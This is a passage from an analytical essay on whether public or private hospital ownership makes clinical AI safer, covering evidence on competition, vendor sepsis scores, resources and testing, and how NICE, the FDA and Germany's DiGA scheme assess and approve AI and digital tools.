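However, Gravelle, Siciliani and Moscelli (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the reform, public hospitals with more rivals reduced quality and lengthened waits for hip and knee replacements. In the 1990s, NHS hospitals could also compete on price. Two studies that Cooper and colleagues review linked competition in that period to more heart-attack deaths, possibly because hospitals moved resources into shorter waits and other things that buyers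 could see. Buyers can't see AI monitoring, so the 1990s may be the more relevant precedent. If competition did work after 2006, it worked mainly among public hospitals, which supports choice more than private ownership.

Patients can hardly leave a provider over an AI tool they don't know about. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults in which 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 46% weren't sure, and 53% felt they had little or no say in the matter. Public systems have the same problem. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* covers a small survey by the UK's Patients Association, in which 71% of the 243 respondents thought it very important that patients are told when AI is used. The charity reported that patients believe this often doesn't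 happen.

Shleifer answered a similar objection about schools by arguing that parents don't need to understand the curriculum because they can ask their neighbours. That works if the neighbours can notice the difference, but a patient's neighbours won't know that the software reading chest scans has got worse since the hospital changed its scanner. Family doctors are better placed because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, they refer many patients with the same condition and learn what happened to them. But a doctor who sees a few cancers diagnosed late at one hospital can't easily tell a software fault from bad luck. Insurers see more cases, but their claims record the treatment patients had, not the findings that were missed.

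Emergency patients cannot choose their hospital. A stroke patient goes where the ambulance takes them, and a patient who develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may already be on the ward. These patients have to rely on the kind of spillover that Cooper and colleagues describe.

Reputation might protect patients, since a hospital that wants future patients or contracts has a reason not to cut corners. But a fault can't damage anyone's reputation until somebody publishes it. Epic, the largest US supplier of patient-record software, sells a score that predicts sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that University of Michigan researchers found the score performed much worse at their hospital than Epic had reported and gave far too many false alarms. Several studies found that a software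 company's sepsis algorithm, apparently the same product, missed most cases, which led to an overhaul in 2022, according to Medicine@Brown, a medical school magazine.

The pressure worked in that case, but only after a state university's hospital, which had its own researchers, tested the tool and published the result. The bad publicity also went to the vendor and not to the many hospitals that had used the score without checking it. Concern for reputation can even discourage hospitals from reporting faults, because doing so makes them look worse. On choice and reputation, then, hospital AI comes close to meeting Shleifer's conditions for state provision, although he would still have considered a non-profit first.

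### Policing from outside

A government may find it easier to discipline a hospital it doesn't own. Suppose an inspector finds that a hospital kept using a triage tool for months after staff reported errors. If the hospital is private, a fine comes out of the owners' profit, and the health minister can take credit for being strict. If the state owns the hospital, the fine moves money from one public budget to another. The minister may also have to explain why a public hospital ignored the warnings, which gives them a reason to keep the matter quiet.

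Shleifer suggests that private schools facing heavy fines might worry more about breaking an agreement with the government than public schools would in a town that wanted them to break it.

A government can get some of this independence without selling its hospitals, by giving the inspector a separate budget and legal protection from ministers. One level of government can also regulate hospitals that another level owns, as state and federal regulators do with American county hospitals. Private hospitals can be hard to regulate too. A regulator will hesitate to close a town's only hospital, whoever owns it, and a large chain can afford a long legal fight.

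### The cost of delay

The last argument is that if a tool saves lives and public hospitals take longer to adopt it, their caution kills people too. *The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026) supports the first part of this argument, that delaying a useful tool does harm. It describes a "comparative distortion" in which governments examine the harm a new technology might do, but not the harm patients suffer while they wait for it. Politicians have a reason to do this, because voters blame them for a visible accident but rarely for a diagnosis that came too late. The paper points to shortages that training more doctors won't fix soon, such as Kenya's 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people.

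The publisher is the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) found that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, gave it $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged $218 million more. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022. The institute's financial tie to a company that gains when governments buy technology faster is a reason to check the institute's evidence, but the argument has other supporters. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* that AI in care does not need to be perfect.

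Agarwal and colleagues address governments and don't argue for private hospitals. Anyone who uses their reasoning to make that argument has to show that the tools save lives in ordinary use, that public owners are slower to adopt them, and that the extra time doesn't prevent a comparable amount of harm.

The institute's main hospital example of lives saved is the sepsis system in San Diego, which it credits with cutting deaths by 17%. Boussina and colleagues, who developed the system, compared 705 days before its introduction with 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% of sepsis patients died, while the team's statistical model predicted 11.4% without the system. They put the difference at 22 lives in five months. But the death rate before the system was introduced was 10.3%, so more than half of the improvement depends on the model's forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Deaths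 fell clearly at one of the two sites but did not change significantly at the other. The team had no comparison hospital and did not measure harm from unnecessary antibiotics. The result is encouraging, and it comes from a public owner that adopted the technology early.

The evidence that public owners are slower is weak, at least in the United States, where for-profit hospitals are no more likely than government ones to use AI. Some of England's public hospitals got stroke software years after others, but there was no private group to compare them with. A proper test would compare when similar public and private hospitals adopted the same effective tool. Some causes of delay also affect public and private hospitals equally. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, warns that if surgeons lead the governance of surgical AI, their standards may favour established practice and slow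 new approaches.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the tool is to work and how quickly the hospital would notice if it didn't. San Diego's 22 lives in 145 days come to about 55 a year. Suppose a similar hospital can adopt a sepsis tool now or spend a year on a test that would settle whether it works. If the tool works, waiting costs 55 lives. If it doesn't, early adoption costs, say, 20 lives a year until someone notices. With *p* as the chance that it works, and a year before anyone would notice a failure, waiting is better when

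20(1 − *p*) > 55*p*,

which means when *p* is below about 27%. A hospital that would notice within three months would lose only 5 lives to a bad tool, so it should wait only if *p* is below about 8%. If nobody would notice for five years, the loss would be 100 lives, and the hospital should test first unless the tool has at least a 65% chance of working.

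## The case that ownership matters less than money, skill and rules

A hospital might notice that its sepsis tool is failing after three months or after five years, and the delay may depend less on who owns the hospital than on whether it employs anyone who can check the tool. Some researchers therefore think that safety depends on money, data staff, membership of a large hospital system, a capable vendor and enforced rules, and that ownership matters only when it changes one of these.

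The argument has three premises:

1. Public and private hospitals get their AI from the same few private vendors.
2. Regulators approve the product, not the owner of the hospital that uses it.
3. Local testing and monitoring fall to the hospital, and hospitals of every kind do more of both when they have money and skilled staff.

If all three hold, two hospitals with the same money, staff, vendor and rules should be about equally safe, whoever owns them.

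### Same vendors and approvals, different budgets

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that three companies, Epic, Oracle and Meditech, supplied the patient-record software of 88% of non-federal hospitals in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among hospitals with predictive AI, 86% of government hospitals and 89% of non-profits used models from their record vendor. A fault in one of those models could therefore affect both government and non-profit hospitals. Only 25% of for-profit hospitals used their record vendor's models, while 79% used models from other outside developers. The argument that hospitals share vendors therefore applies better to government and non-profit hospitals than to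 for-profit ones.

Hospitals that rely on their record vendors may not have equally capable ones, because access to a capable vendor depends partly on what a hospital can afford. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading record system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

Approval applies to a device in every hospital that uses it, so it can't explain a difference between public and private owners, and it can't ensure that the device works everywhere. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues note in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (2025) that the same decision-support tool reduced sepsis deaths in one setting and had no effect in another. They argue that US rules focus on the product and wrongly assume that all providers are equally able to check it. Oversight does vary with the software's purpose. Paige Nong, a health-policy researcher at the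 University of Minnesota, told the podcast Tradeoffs (2025) that regulators cover clinical tools fairly well but have no comparable system for billing and scheduling. Software that sends unpaid bills to debt collectors sooner can seriously harm patients financially.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about resources, best known from a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues. They found that many hospitals had not tested their predictive models on their own patients, and that testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a chain or built their own models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) quotes Nong's warning of a "growing digital divide": richer hospitals can design and test models for their own patients, while poorer ones buy products that may have been designed for very different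 patients. Chang and colleagues' figures for the following year show a similar pattern, with a gap in accuracy testing between chain and independent hospitals nearly twice as wide as the gap between non-profit and government ones.

Nong's team also suggested why hospitals skip tests. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists their reasons as cost, lack of technical capacity, underestimating the harm, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required. Most of these come down to money, skill or rules. The exception is the financial incentive, because supporters of both public and private ownership claim that their preferred owner has a better one.

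North Country HealthCare, which runs 13 primary care clinics in rural Arizona, is an example of a provider that lacks resources. Its quality officer told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the clinics' Wi-Fi didn't always work and that the vendor would stop supporting their record system within a few years. Mark Sendak, a data scientist at Duke University, said in the same article that many such providers have no data scientists and probably shouldn't hire any, since data scientists are expensive and bring in no revenue from patients. A hospital chain can share one data science team among dozens of hospitals. Nong told Tradeoffs that poorer hospitals must either use tools they can't check, which risks harm from errors, or avoid AI, which risks harm from delay.

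### Supplying skill without changing the owner

If the problem is a lack of resources, a government can supply them without changing who owns the service. Gulamali and colleagues want governments to do this before enforcing strict rules on AI. They argue that a law requiring every hospital to validate its AI locally would force the poorest hospitals to stop using it. They propose publicly funded support hubs to help smaller providers choose, test and monitor tools.

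The precedent is a set of regional centres that the US government created in 2010 to help small practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had fully or partly adopted electronic records, compared with 58% of other practices. The practices that signed up were probably already keener, and adopting a record system is easier to measure than using AI safely. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in the proposal, because they work for Epic or for law firms, and the paper names vendors and law firms as possible sources of support. The Health AI Partnership, the group behind the paper, had only five providers in its pilot scheme when Healthcare Dive reported on it.

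### When the owner decides the budget

Critics of the resources argument reply that owners help decide how much money and how many staff a hospital has. Public managers need political support to raise revenue for new obligations. Private-equity owners sometimes sell a hospital's buildings and rent them back. Friebel and colleagues note that this may limit what the hospital can do in the long run. Adjusting for resources can therefore hide part of the effect of ownership, just as adjusting for size can.

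Ownership can affect safety in two ways:

- **Indirect effect:** owner → money, staff, chain membership and vendor → testing and monitoring → safety
- **Direct effect:** owner → what managers do with the resources they have → testing and monitoring → safety

The total effect of ownership on safety is its direct effect plus its indirect effect through resources. Resources are mediators here, meaning they lie on the path between a cause and its result. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics-education researchers, says that researchers estimating a total effect should not control for a mediator, because doing so blocks the indirect path.

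In an invented example, 30% of public hospitals and 70% of private ones have a data team. Hospitals with a team test their AI far more often, but private managers are slightly less careful than public ones with the same resources.

| Hospitals that test (invented) | With a data team | Without one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 30% | 45% |
| Private | 75% | 25% | 60% |

Among hospitals with equal resources, public ones are 5 percentage points more likely to test their AI, but overall, private ones are 15 points more likely to. If private ownership is the reason private hospitals have more data teams, it raises the chance of testing by 20 points through those teams and lowers it by 5 points directly, for a total effect of +15. But if private hospitals have more teams only because they are in richer cities, the 20 points have nothing to do with ownership, and selling a public hospital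 would lower its chance of testing by 5 points. The table would look the same in either case, so researchers also need to know what happens to a hospital's budget when its ownership changes.

Even the 5-point figure could be misleading. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, warns that estimates of a direct effect are biased when an unrecorded factor influences both the mediator and the result. For example, a good chief executive may both hire data staff and insist on testing.

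Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 64% of government hospitals did not report using generative AI in their record system or planning to within a year, compared with 38% of non-profits. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for record vendor, chain membership, operating margin, experience with predictive AI and other factors. That fits the view that resources explain the gap. But if county ownership is part of the reason a hospital has a thin margin or a weaker vendor, the adjustment has removed some of the effect of ownership.

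Other studies still find a gap after adjustment. In *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Chen and Yan (2026) compared hospitals' use of three types of AI both inside and outside their record system. Chain members were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use AI in both places, and non-government hospitals were 16 to 18 points more likely than government ones. Chen and Yan did not adjust for vendor or operating margin, which might account for the remaining gap. Richwine and colleagues did, and found smaller differences between non-profit and government hospitals than between chain and independent ones. Resources therefore probably matter more than ownership for adoption, but nobody has shown that ownership affects adoption only through resources. These studies also measure use, so they are better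 evidence about delay than about errors.

### Which effect should guide the choice of owner?

A policymaker choosing an owner should usually care about the total effect of ownership, because each owner brings its own budget. When a county sells its hospital to a chain, the hospital gets the chain's data team as well as its managers.

The direct effect is the better guide when the policymaker can set resources separately. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes a "controlled direct effect", the effect a cause would have if the mediator were at the same level for everyone. It is relevant when that level is desirable for everyone and can be achieved feasibly and ethically. In the invented example, a government that paid for a data team in every hospital should prefer public ownership, because 80% of public hospitals would then test their AI, compared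 with 75% of private ones. A government that left budgets to the owners should prefer private ownership, assuming that ownership causes the difference in data teams.

In an intermediate case, a government might sell public hospitals on condition that the buyer keeps their data staffing at current levels. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) covers such policies, which block one causal path without giving everyone the same resources. In the example, testing at those hospitals would fall from 45% to 40%.

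Some resources that seem to come with private ownership are available without it. The hospital survey that Chang and colleagues use counts a hospital as part of a system if a central organisation manages it under contract, so a county hospital can join a system without being sold. Selling is harder to justify the more of these resources a public owner can get by contract.

### When enforcement depends on the owner

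Rules raise a harder problem, because regulators may not enforce them equally on public and private operators. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, compared public and similar private facilities under two US environmental laws. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to break clean-air rules. Among violators, public facilities were 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities were 29% more likely to commit monitoring violations, which are probably the closest parallel to skipped checks on AI.

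It is difficult to fine a public body that would pay with public money, and Teodoro and Konisky point out that public managers also have to balance compliance against other goals, such as keeping the service affordable. Their findings support Shleifer's suggestion that private owners may worry more about penalties. However, the data are more than a decade old and concern air and water, and no comparable study exists for AI in hospitals.

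Public hospitals also have obligations that private ones mostly do not have, such as answering freedom-of-information requests, so public ownership may weaken some rules and strengthen others. A legislature can pay for a data team in any hospital, but it will have more trouble making inspectors as strict with public hospitals as with private ones. The resources argument is therefore more convincing about money and skill than about rules. Teodoro and Konisky's possible remedies include subsidies for public agencies and different incentives for regulators, but also privatisation.

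### Four questions that divide the three positions

The three positions give different answers to four questions about any organisation that uses AI:

| Question | Public ownership is safer | Private ownership is safer | Ownership matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before use? | Public systems, which can share one evaluation | Private owners, who keep more of the gain from choosing well | Organisations with money and data staff |
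| Who monitors afterwards? | Public managers, who can't pocket the savings from skipping checks | Private owners with a reputation to protect or a payment to earn | Organisations with enough staff, outside help or an enforced duty |
| Who gains from an error? | Private owners, when the error cuts costs or raises income | Few owners for long, because customers leave and regulators impose fines | Any organisation whose budget benefits, public or private |
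| Who is held to account? | Public bodies, through elections and disclosure | Private owners, because regulators punish them more readily | Whoever the rules name, if someone enforces them |

Money and skill explain least when an error benefits the organisation that made it. A small clinic might miss a billing fault because it has nobody to look for one. A large insurer could find within days that its software was rejecting valid claims and still have a financial reason to leave the software running. Hiring more data staff would help the clinic's patients but wouldn't necessarily help the insurer's customers.

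## Evaluation before use: health technology assessment in public and market systems

Before a hospital relies on an AI tool, a device regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell it. The tool may then undergo a health technology assessment to determine whether it is worth using. England, Germany and the United States all regulate sales, but they differ in who does the assessment, if anyone does, and in what happens to a tool that fails it.

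### How NICE reaches a verdict

In England, NICE assesses technologies for the NHS, but only those it selects. Since May 2024 a single board has chosen the topics for all its guidance, according to NICE. Under its manual for medical technology, last updated in December (NICE, 2025), staff first spend about ten weeks on a scope, which fixes the use, the patients and the current care they will compare the tool with. They won't assess a product for a use that its regulatory approval doesn't cover.

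Over the next 12 to 30 weeks, reviewers, often an outside academic group, search for studies and usually build an economic model. Companies answer requests for evidence and can correct factual errors, but they can't remove a product from the assessment just by asking. A committee then drafts recommendations and consults on them. NICE publishes the reviewers' report and its replies to comments alongside the final guidance, so any hospital can see the reasoning.

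New AI tools rarely have enough evidence for a full assessment. NICE therefore runs a shorter one, which it used to call early value assessment and now calls early-use assessment. The committee decides whether the tool could plausibly meet a need and offer value for money, and whether hospitals can manage the risks. It can reach one of three verdicts:

- hospitals may use the tool and pay for it from core NHS funds while the company collects specified evidence, normally within three years;
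- the tool needs more research, and only companies, research grants or other non-core money may pay for it;
- the NHS should not use it.

The company must organise and fund the studies. NICE checks progress after six months, after a year and then annually. It can withdraw the recommendation if the company stops collecting evidence or a serious safety concern appears.

### Five products for finding fractures

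NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), for example, assesses software that marks suspected fractures for the first person to read an X-ray. In urgent care, that is usually a nurse or emergency doctor, and a radiologist's definitive report may follow days or weeks later. Staff miss a fracture or diagnose it late in around 3% to 10% of cases.

NICE allowed hospitals to use four products for a two-year evidence period: Rayvolve and TechCare Alert for patients of any age, and BoneView and RBfracture for patients aged two and over. It restricted a fifth, qMSK, to research because the reviewers found no study that compared staff reading X-rays with and without it. Yet qMSK had a class IIb CE mark, a higher risk class than the other four, so a product can satisfy the device regulator without any evidence that it helps the staff who use it.

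The reviewers found 16 relevant studies. In one, emergency doctors detected 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with BoneView. Others reported that detection rose from 74% to 83% with RBfracture and from 79% to 94% with Rayvolve. None of the key studies found more false alarms.

The committee thought these gains were probably too large. Most studies used old X-rays, which the readers saw without the patient or the case notes, and none took place in a British urgent care centre. Some counted the software's own result as part of the correct answer. The unaided readers also did worse than clinical experts would expect in practice, and a doctor who misses 39 fractures in 100 leaves the software far more to find than one who misses 3 to 10. If staff really miss only 3 to 10 in 100, even perfect software could add no more than that, so the 13 extra fractures in the BoneView study would be impossible.

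Costs were uncertain too. Two companies gave no price, so the reviewers assumed £1 per scan. Experts' estimates of the software's setup cost ranged from £1,200 to £120,000. In the model, BoneView, RBfracture and TechCare Alert were better value than unaided reading at £20,000 per QALY, but in most cases the margin of error was wide enough to include zero benefit.

The committee approved the four products anyway because it judged the clinical risk to be low. A trained person still makes the treatment decision, and a radiologist or specialist radiographer writes the final report. The committee suggested that staff read the X-ray before looking at the software's answer, so that they keep their skills and don't overlook other conditions. Hospitals also need a local rule for cases where staff and the software disagree.

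This arrangement is reasonable if the evidence is produced. The companies have to pay for it, but a clinical expert told the committee that monitoring after sale still relies on NHS staff to collect the data. The evidence period ends in January 2027, and in May 2026 NICE listed a new fracture assessment as awaiting development.

### NICE's verdicts so far

Nobody seems to have published a full count of verdicts for individual AI products. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, 2026) counts 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations since 2010, six of them still in progress. The total includes apps and web platforms that may not use AI. Of the 27 published evaluations, 23 allow early or routine use of at least some of the products, and 15 list missing data on effectiveness as an essential gap.

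A year earlier, Leonard, Warttig and Gildea (2025), in *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, had found 16 NICE documents on AI, published or in preparation, 10 of which restricted it to research. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Harmala and colleagues, who work for NICE, count an evaluation as positive if it clears even one product, and they include tools without AI. Leonard and colleagues work for a consultancy, and their summary doesn't explain how they classified mixed verdicts such as the one on fractures.

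Verdicts on particular uses of AI give a better idea of how strict NICE is:

| Use of AI | Date of guidance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT scans | July 2023 | More research needed |
| Chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer | September 2023 | More research needed |
| Stroke scans | January 2024 | Three products allowed, with conditions |
| Fractures on X-rays | January 2025 | Four products allowed for two years, one restricted to research |
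| Bowel polyps during colonoscopy | March 2026 | Five products allowed for four years to find polyps; research only for judging their type |

NICE has refused tools that were already on sale. *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images* (Colquitt, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) found no study that met its review criteria. *Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making*, an analysis of NICE's evaluations of digital mental health tools, found that NICE had recommended two of 30 products for routine use.

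The NHS has a legal duty to fund medicines that NICE approves in a technology appraisal. For most other technology, local NHS bodies decide whether to buy it even after a favourable verdict, as *NICE's evolving HealthTech approach*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains. That is changing for a few products. According to Digital Health, NICE planned to extend its technology appraisals to digital tools from April 2026. NICE announced that the first topics include AI that examines breast and prostate tissue samples, and that the NHS will fund this AI nationally if the verdict is favourable.

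### From FDA clearance to the hospital committee

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device has the same purpose as one already on sale and is about as safe and effective. The manufacturer doesn't have to run a trial in which doctors use the software on new patients. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget.

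Some software needs no clearance at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, that took certain tools for advising clinicians out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous readings from a monitor;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
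- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and does not give a specific diagnosis or order a treatment;
- it explains the basis of its advice well enough that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Fracture software fails the first criterion because it reads images, so it remains a device. Risk scores are harder to classify. In 2022 the FDA treated software that calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the guidance issued on 6 January 2026 drops that statement. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules for some of these scores, even though they may still fail the legal test. It also intends not to enforce the rules for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

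One example in the FDA's guidance is a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The manufacturer can now sell it without review. A version that predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours would still need review, because doctors would have little time to question the prediction. The guidance doesn't give a cutoff between the two cases.

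Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who write for device companies, welcome much of the change, but they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since an unvalidated risk score can mislead a doctor. The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment. A day later it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). When the FDA reviews less software, patient safety depends more on the buyer.

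Medicare could act as a second check because it pays for so much hospital care, but it rarely rules on a particular AI tool. It pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, and they normally buy software out of that money. Medicare temporarily pays extra for a few products. In 2020, for example, it agreed to pay up to $1,040 each time a hospital used Viz's stroke software. Medicare can also cover a treatment only for patients who take part in a study, much like NICE's early-use verdict, but it has mostly done this for procedures, implants and scans. Congress has barred it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover.

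The nearest American counterpart to NICE is a private non-profit in Boston, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER). It reviews the evidence on a treatment and estimates its cost per QALY. An independent panel votes on the evidence at a public meeting, and ICER publishes the price at which the treatment would be good value, usually based on $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY. Insurers use these reports when they negotiate prices, but no insurer or hospital has to follow them. ICER mainly reviews new medicines. In 2023 ICER and the Peterson Health Technology Institute, another non-profit, published a framework for assessing digital health tools, but a hospital choosing triage software will seldom find an ICER review of it.

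Medical societies sometimes fill the gap. In March 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against AI that finds polyps during colonoscopy, citing "very low certainty of evidence", as Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025) reports. A year later NICE, facing much the same uncertainty, let NHS hospitals use five such products for four years while researchers find out whether they lead to the detection of more cancers, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. American hospitals could keep using such software without anyone having to collect that evidence.

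The hospital makes the final decision on whether to use a tool. A large hospital may have a committee of doctors, data specialists, lawyers and purchasing staff, which can study the vendor's evidence or run the tool in the background on the hospital's own patients before anyone acts on its output. In *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association advises hospital leaders to look more closely at how manufacturers tested their products.

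### What recalls show about clearance

The association was responding to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a study in *JAMA Health Forum* of recalls, which are corrections or withdrawals of faulty devices. The researchers searched the FDA's recall database for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared by November 2024. They also recorded whether the FDA's public summary of each device described a test on existing data, a prospective trial, which follows new patients, or no clinical validation.

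Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, often more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for year of clearance, medical specialty and type of manufacturer. For a device with a 4% chance of recall, that would mean a chance of about 10%. Devices from "public companies", meaning companies listed on the stock market rather than owned by the state, had 5.9 times the odds. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch products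 too early. But the analysis did not adjust for sales, and people are more likely to notice faults in widely used products.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser, Caiani and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be zero. Recalls were also more common among devices that staff had reportedly used incorrectly, although that estimate was uncertain too.

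Missing validation is therefore a plausible warning sign of recalls, but not a proven cause. The studies also provide no evidence on hospital ownership, because a recall applies to a device in every hospital that uses it. They do support evaluating devices after clearance, which no national body in the United States does for either county hospitals or for-profit chains.

### Germany's provisional listing of health apps

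Germany has used conditional approval for longer than NICE has for most AI, with firmer deadlines and a fuller public record. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe digital health applications (DiGA), which statutory health insurers must pay for. Many are courses for conditions such as depression, tinnitus or obesity. They are an imperfect guide to hospital AI because only some depend on AI and they are made for patients rather than hospital staff, but they show what happens when a state admits digital products before the evidence is complete.

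The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has three months to check an application's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and benefit to patients. A low-risk product without proof of benefit can join the list provisionally. Its manufacturer then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. Products in the higher risk class IIb must have the proof from the start.

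GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, counts 74 applications admitted by the end of 2025. Fourteen had proof of benefit from the start and were listed permanently. The other 60 were admitted provisionally. Of these, 34 later became permanent, 16 came off the list and 10 were still on trial. A fifth of the 34 stayed on the list only with a narrower scope. Almost a third of the 50 trials that had ended failed to show a benefit.

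The insurers see this as a reason to abolish provisional listing. Manufacturers set their own price in the first year, €544 on average by 2025, while the prices negotiated later average €227. The insurers paid nearly €8 million in first-year fees for products that BfArM later removed, and they have no legal right to a refund. They also complain that some manufacturers advertise "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their trials are still running.

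Removal can be slow as well. The migraine application sinCephalea entered the list in October 2022, and BfArM removed it after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit. A court ordered BfArM to list it again while the manufacturer's legal challenge continued. The manufacturer became insolvent in early 2025, and insurers will probably never recover their possible claims of more than €10 million. The application came off the list in January 2026.

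The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the manufacturers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, stresses that the makers of all permanently listed applications had submitted randomised controlled trials. The medical technology association BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and says some of the requirements are opaque or very demanding. Insurers and manufacturers both have money at stake, but their claims are compatible. The deadline seems to have produced stronger evidence than NICE had for fracture software, but at the cost of paying for 16 products that never proved their benefit.

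### Owner, payer or assessor?

England has mostly public hospitals, one main payer and a national assessor, so England alone can't show which of these produces evaluation before use. Countries that combine them differently are more informative. Canada's provinces pay for hospital care, but most Canadian hospitals are legally separate non-profits. *First Comprehensive Assessment Of Artificial Intelligence At Canada’s Drug Agency* (Young, Lachance and colleagues, 2025) describes the national assessor's review of RapidAI, the stroke software used in Worcestershire. The review covered accuracy, effectiveness, cost, ethics and the equipment hospitals would need, and an expert panel then made recommendations on the software's use.

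| Country | Hospitals | Payers | National assessment of AI or digital tools | Effect of an unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Mostly public | One main public payer | NICE, for selected topics | No core NHS funding |
| Germany | Mostly non-profit or private by number | Many statutory insurers | BfArM, for patients' applications | Insurers stop paying |
| Canada | Mostly non-profit | Provincial governments | Canada's Drug Agency, for selected topics | Advice to the provinces |
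| United States | Mostly non-profit | Public programmes and private insurers | None; ICER's reviews are voluntary | None required |

Health technology assessment does not require public ownership. Germany assesses digital applications, although fewer than a third of its hospitals are public and family doctors, most of whom run private practices, write about half the prescriptions for these applications. Public ownership does not guarantee an assessment either, as Sweden's separate regional evaluations and America's county hospitals show.

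Health technology assessment doesn't require a single payer either. Germany has dozens of statutory insurers that compete for members but must all follow the same coverage list. The Netherlands relies more on private organizations. Its hospitals are private non-profits and its insurers are private companies, but a state institute still advises on what basic insurance must cover.

In the countries where an assessment is binding, a public body decides which products qualify and payers must act on the decision. NICE's restriction on qMSK works this way, but it limits only what core NHS money can buy, so a private clinic in England that charges its own patients could still use the software under its CE mark. ICER has the expertise, but no payer has to follow its assessments. A government could therefore create a binding assessment without buying hospitals, and Congress could attach one to Medicare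 payments in the United States.

Coverage is a separate problem. Germany's list leaves out most software that hospital staff use, so a German hospital that wants AI for reading X-rays largely has to judge it alone, like an American one. NICE covers hospital AI but often publishes its guidance late. Nagaratnam and colleagues' figures imply that 82 of England's 107 acute stroke hospitals, all of them public, were already using some kind of stroke AI by early 2023. NICE didn't publish its guidance until January 2024, and before then it had issued only a 2020 briefing on AI for brain scans.

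Ownership may matter more once a tool is in conditional use. NICE's plan for fracture software depends on hospitals recording missed fractures, referrals and software failures, and the state can instruct its own hospitals to take part. Germany could make manufacturers responsible for collecting data instead because a company can run a trial of a patient app without much help from a hospital, whereas a trial of software in an emergency department needs the department's staff and records. A payer could also pay private hospitals only if they collect the data, but it would have to check that they were doing so.

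## Chest X-ray software in the NHS, from assessment to national rollout

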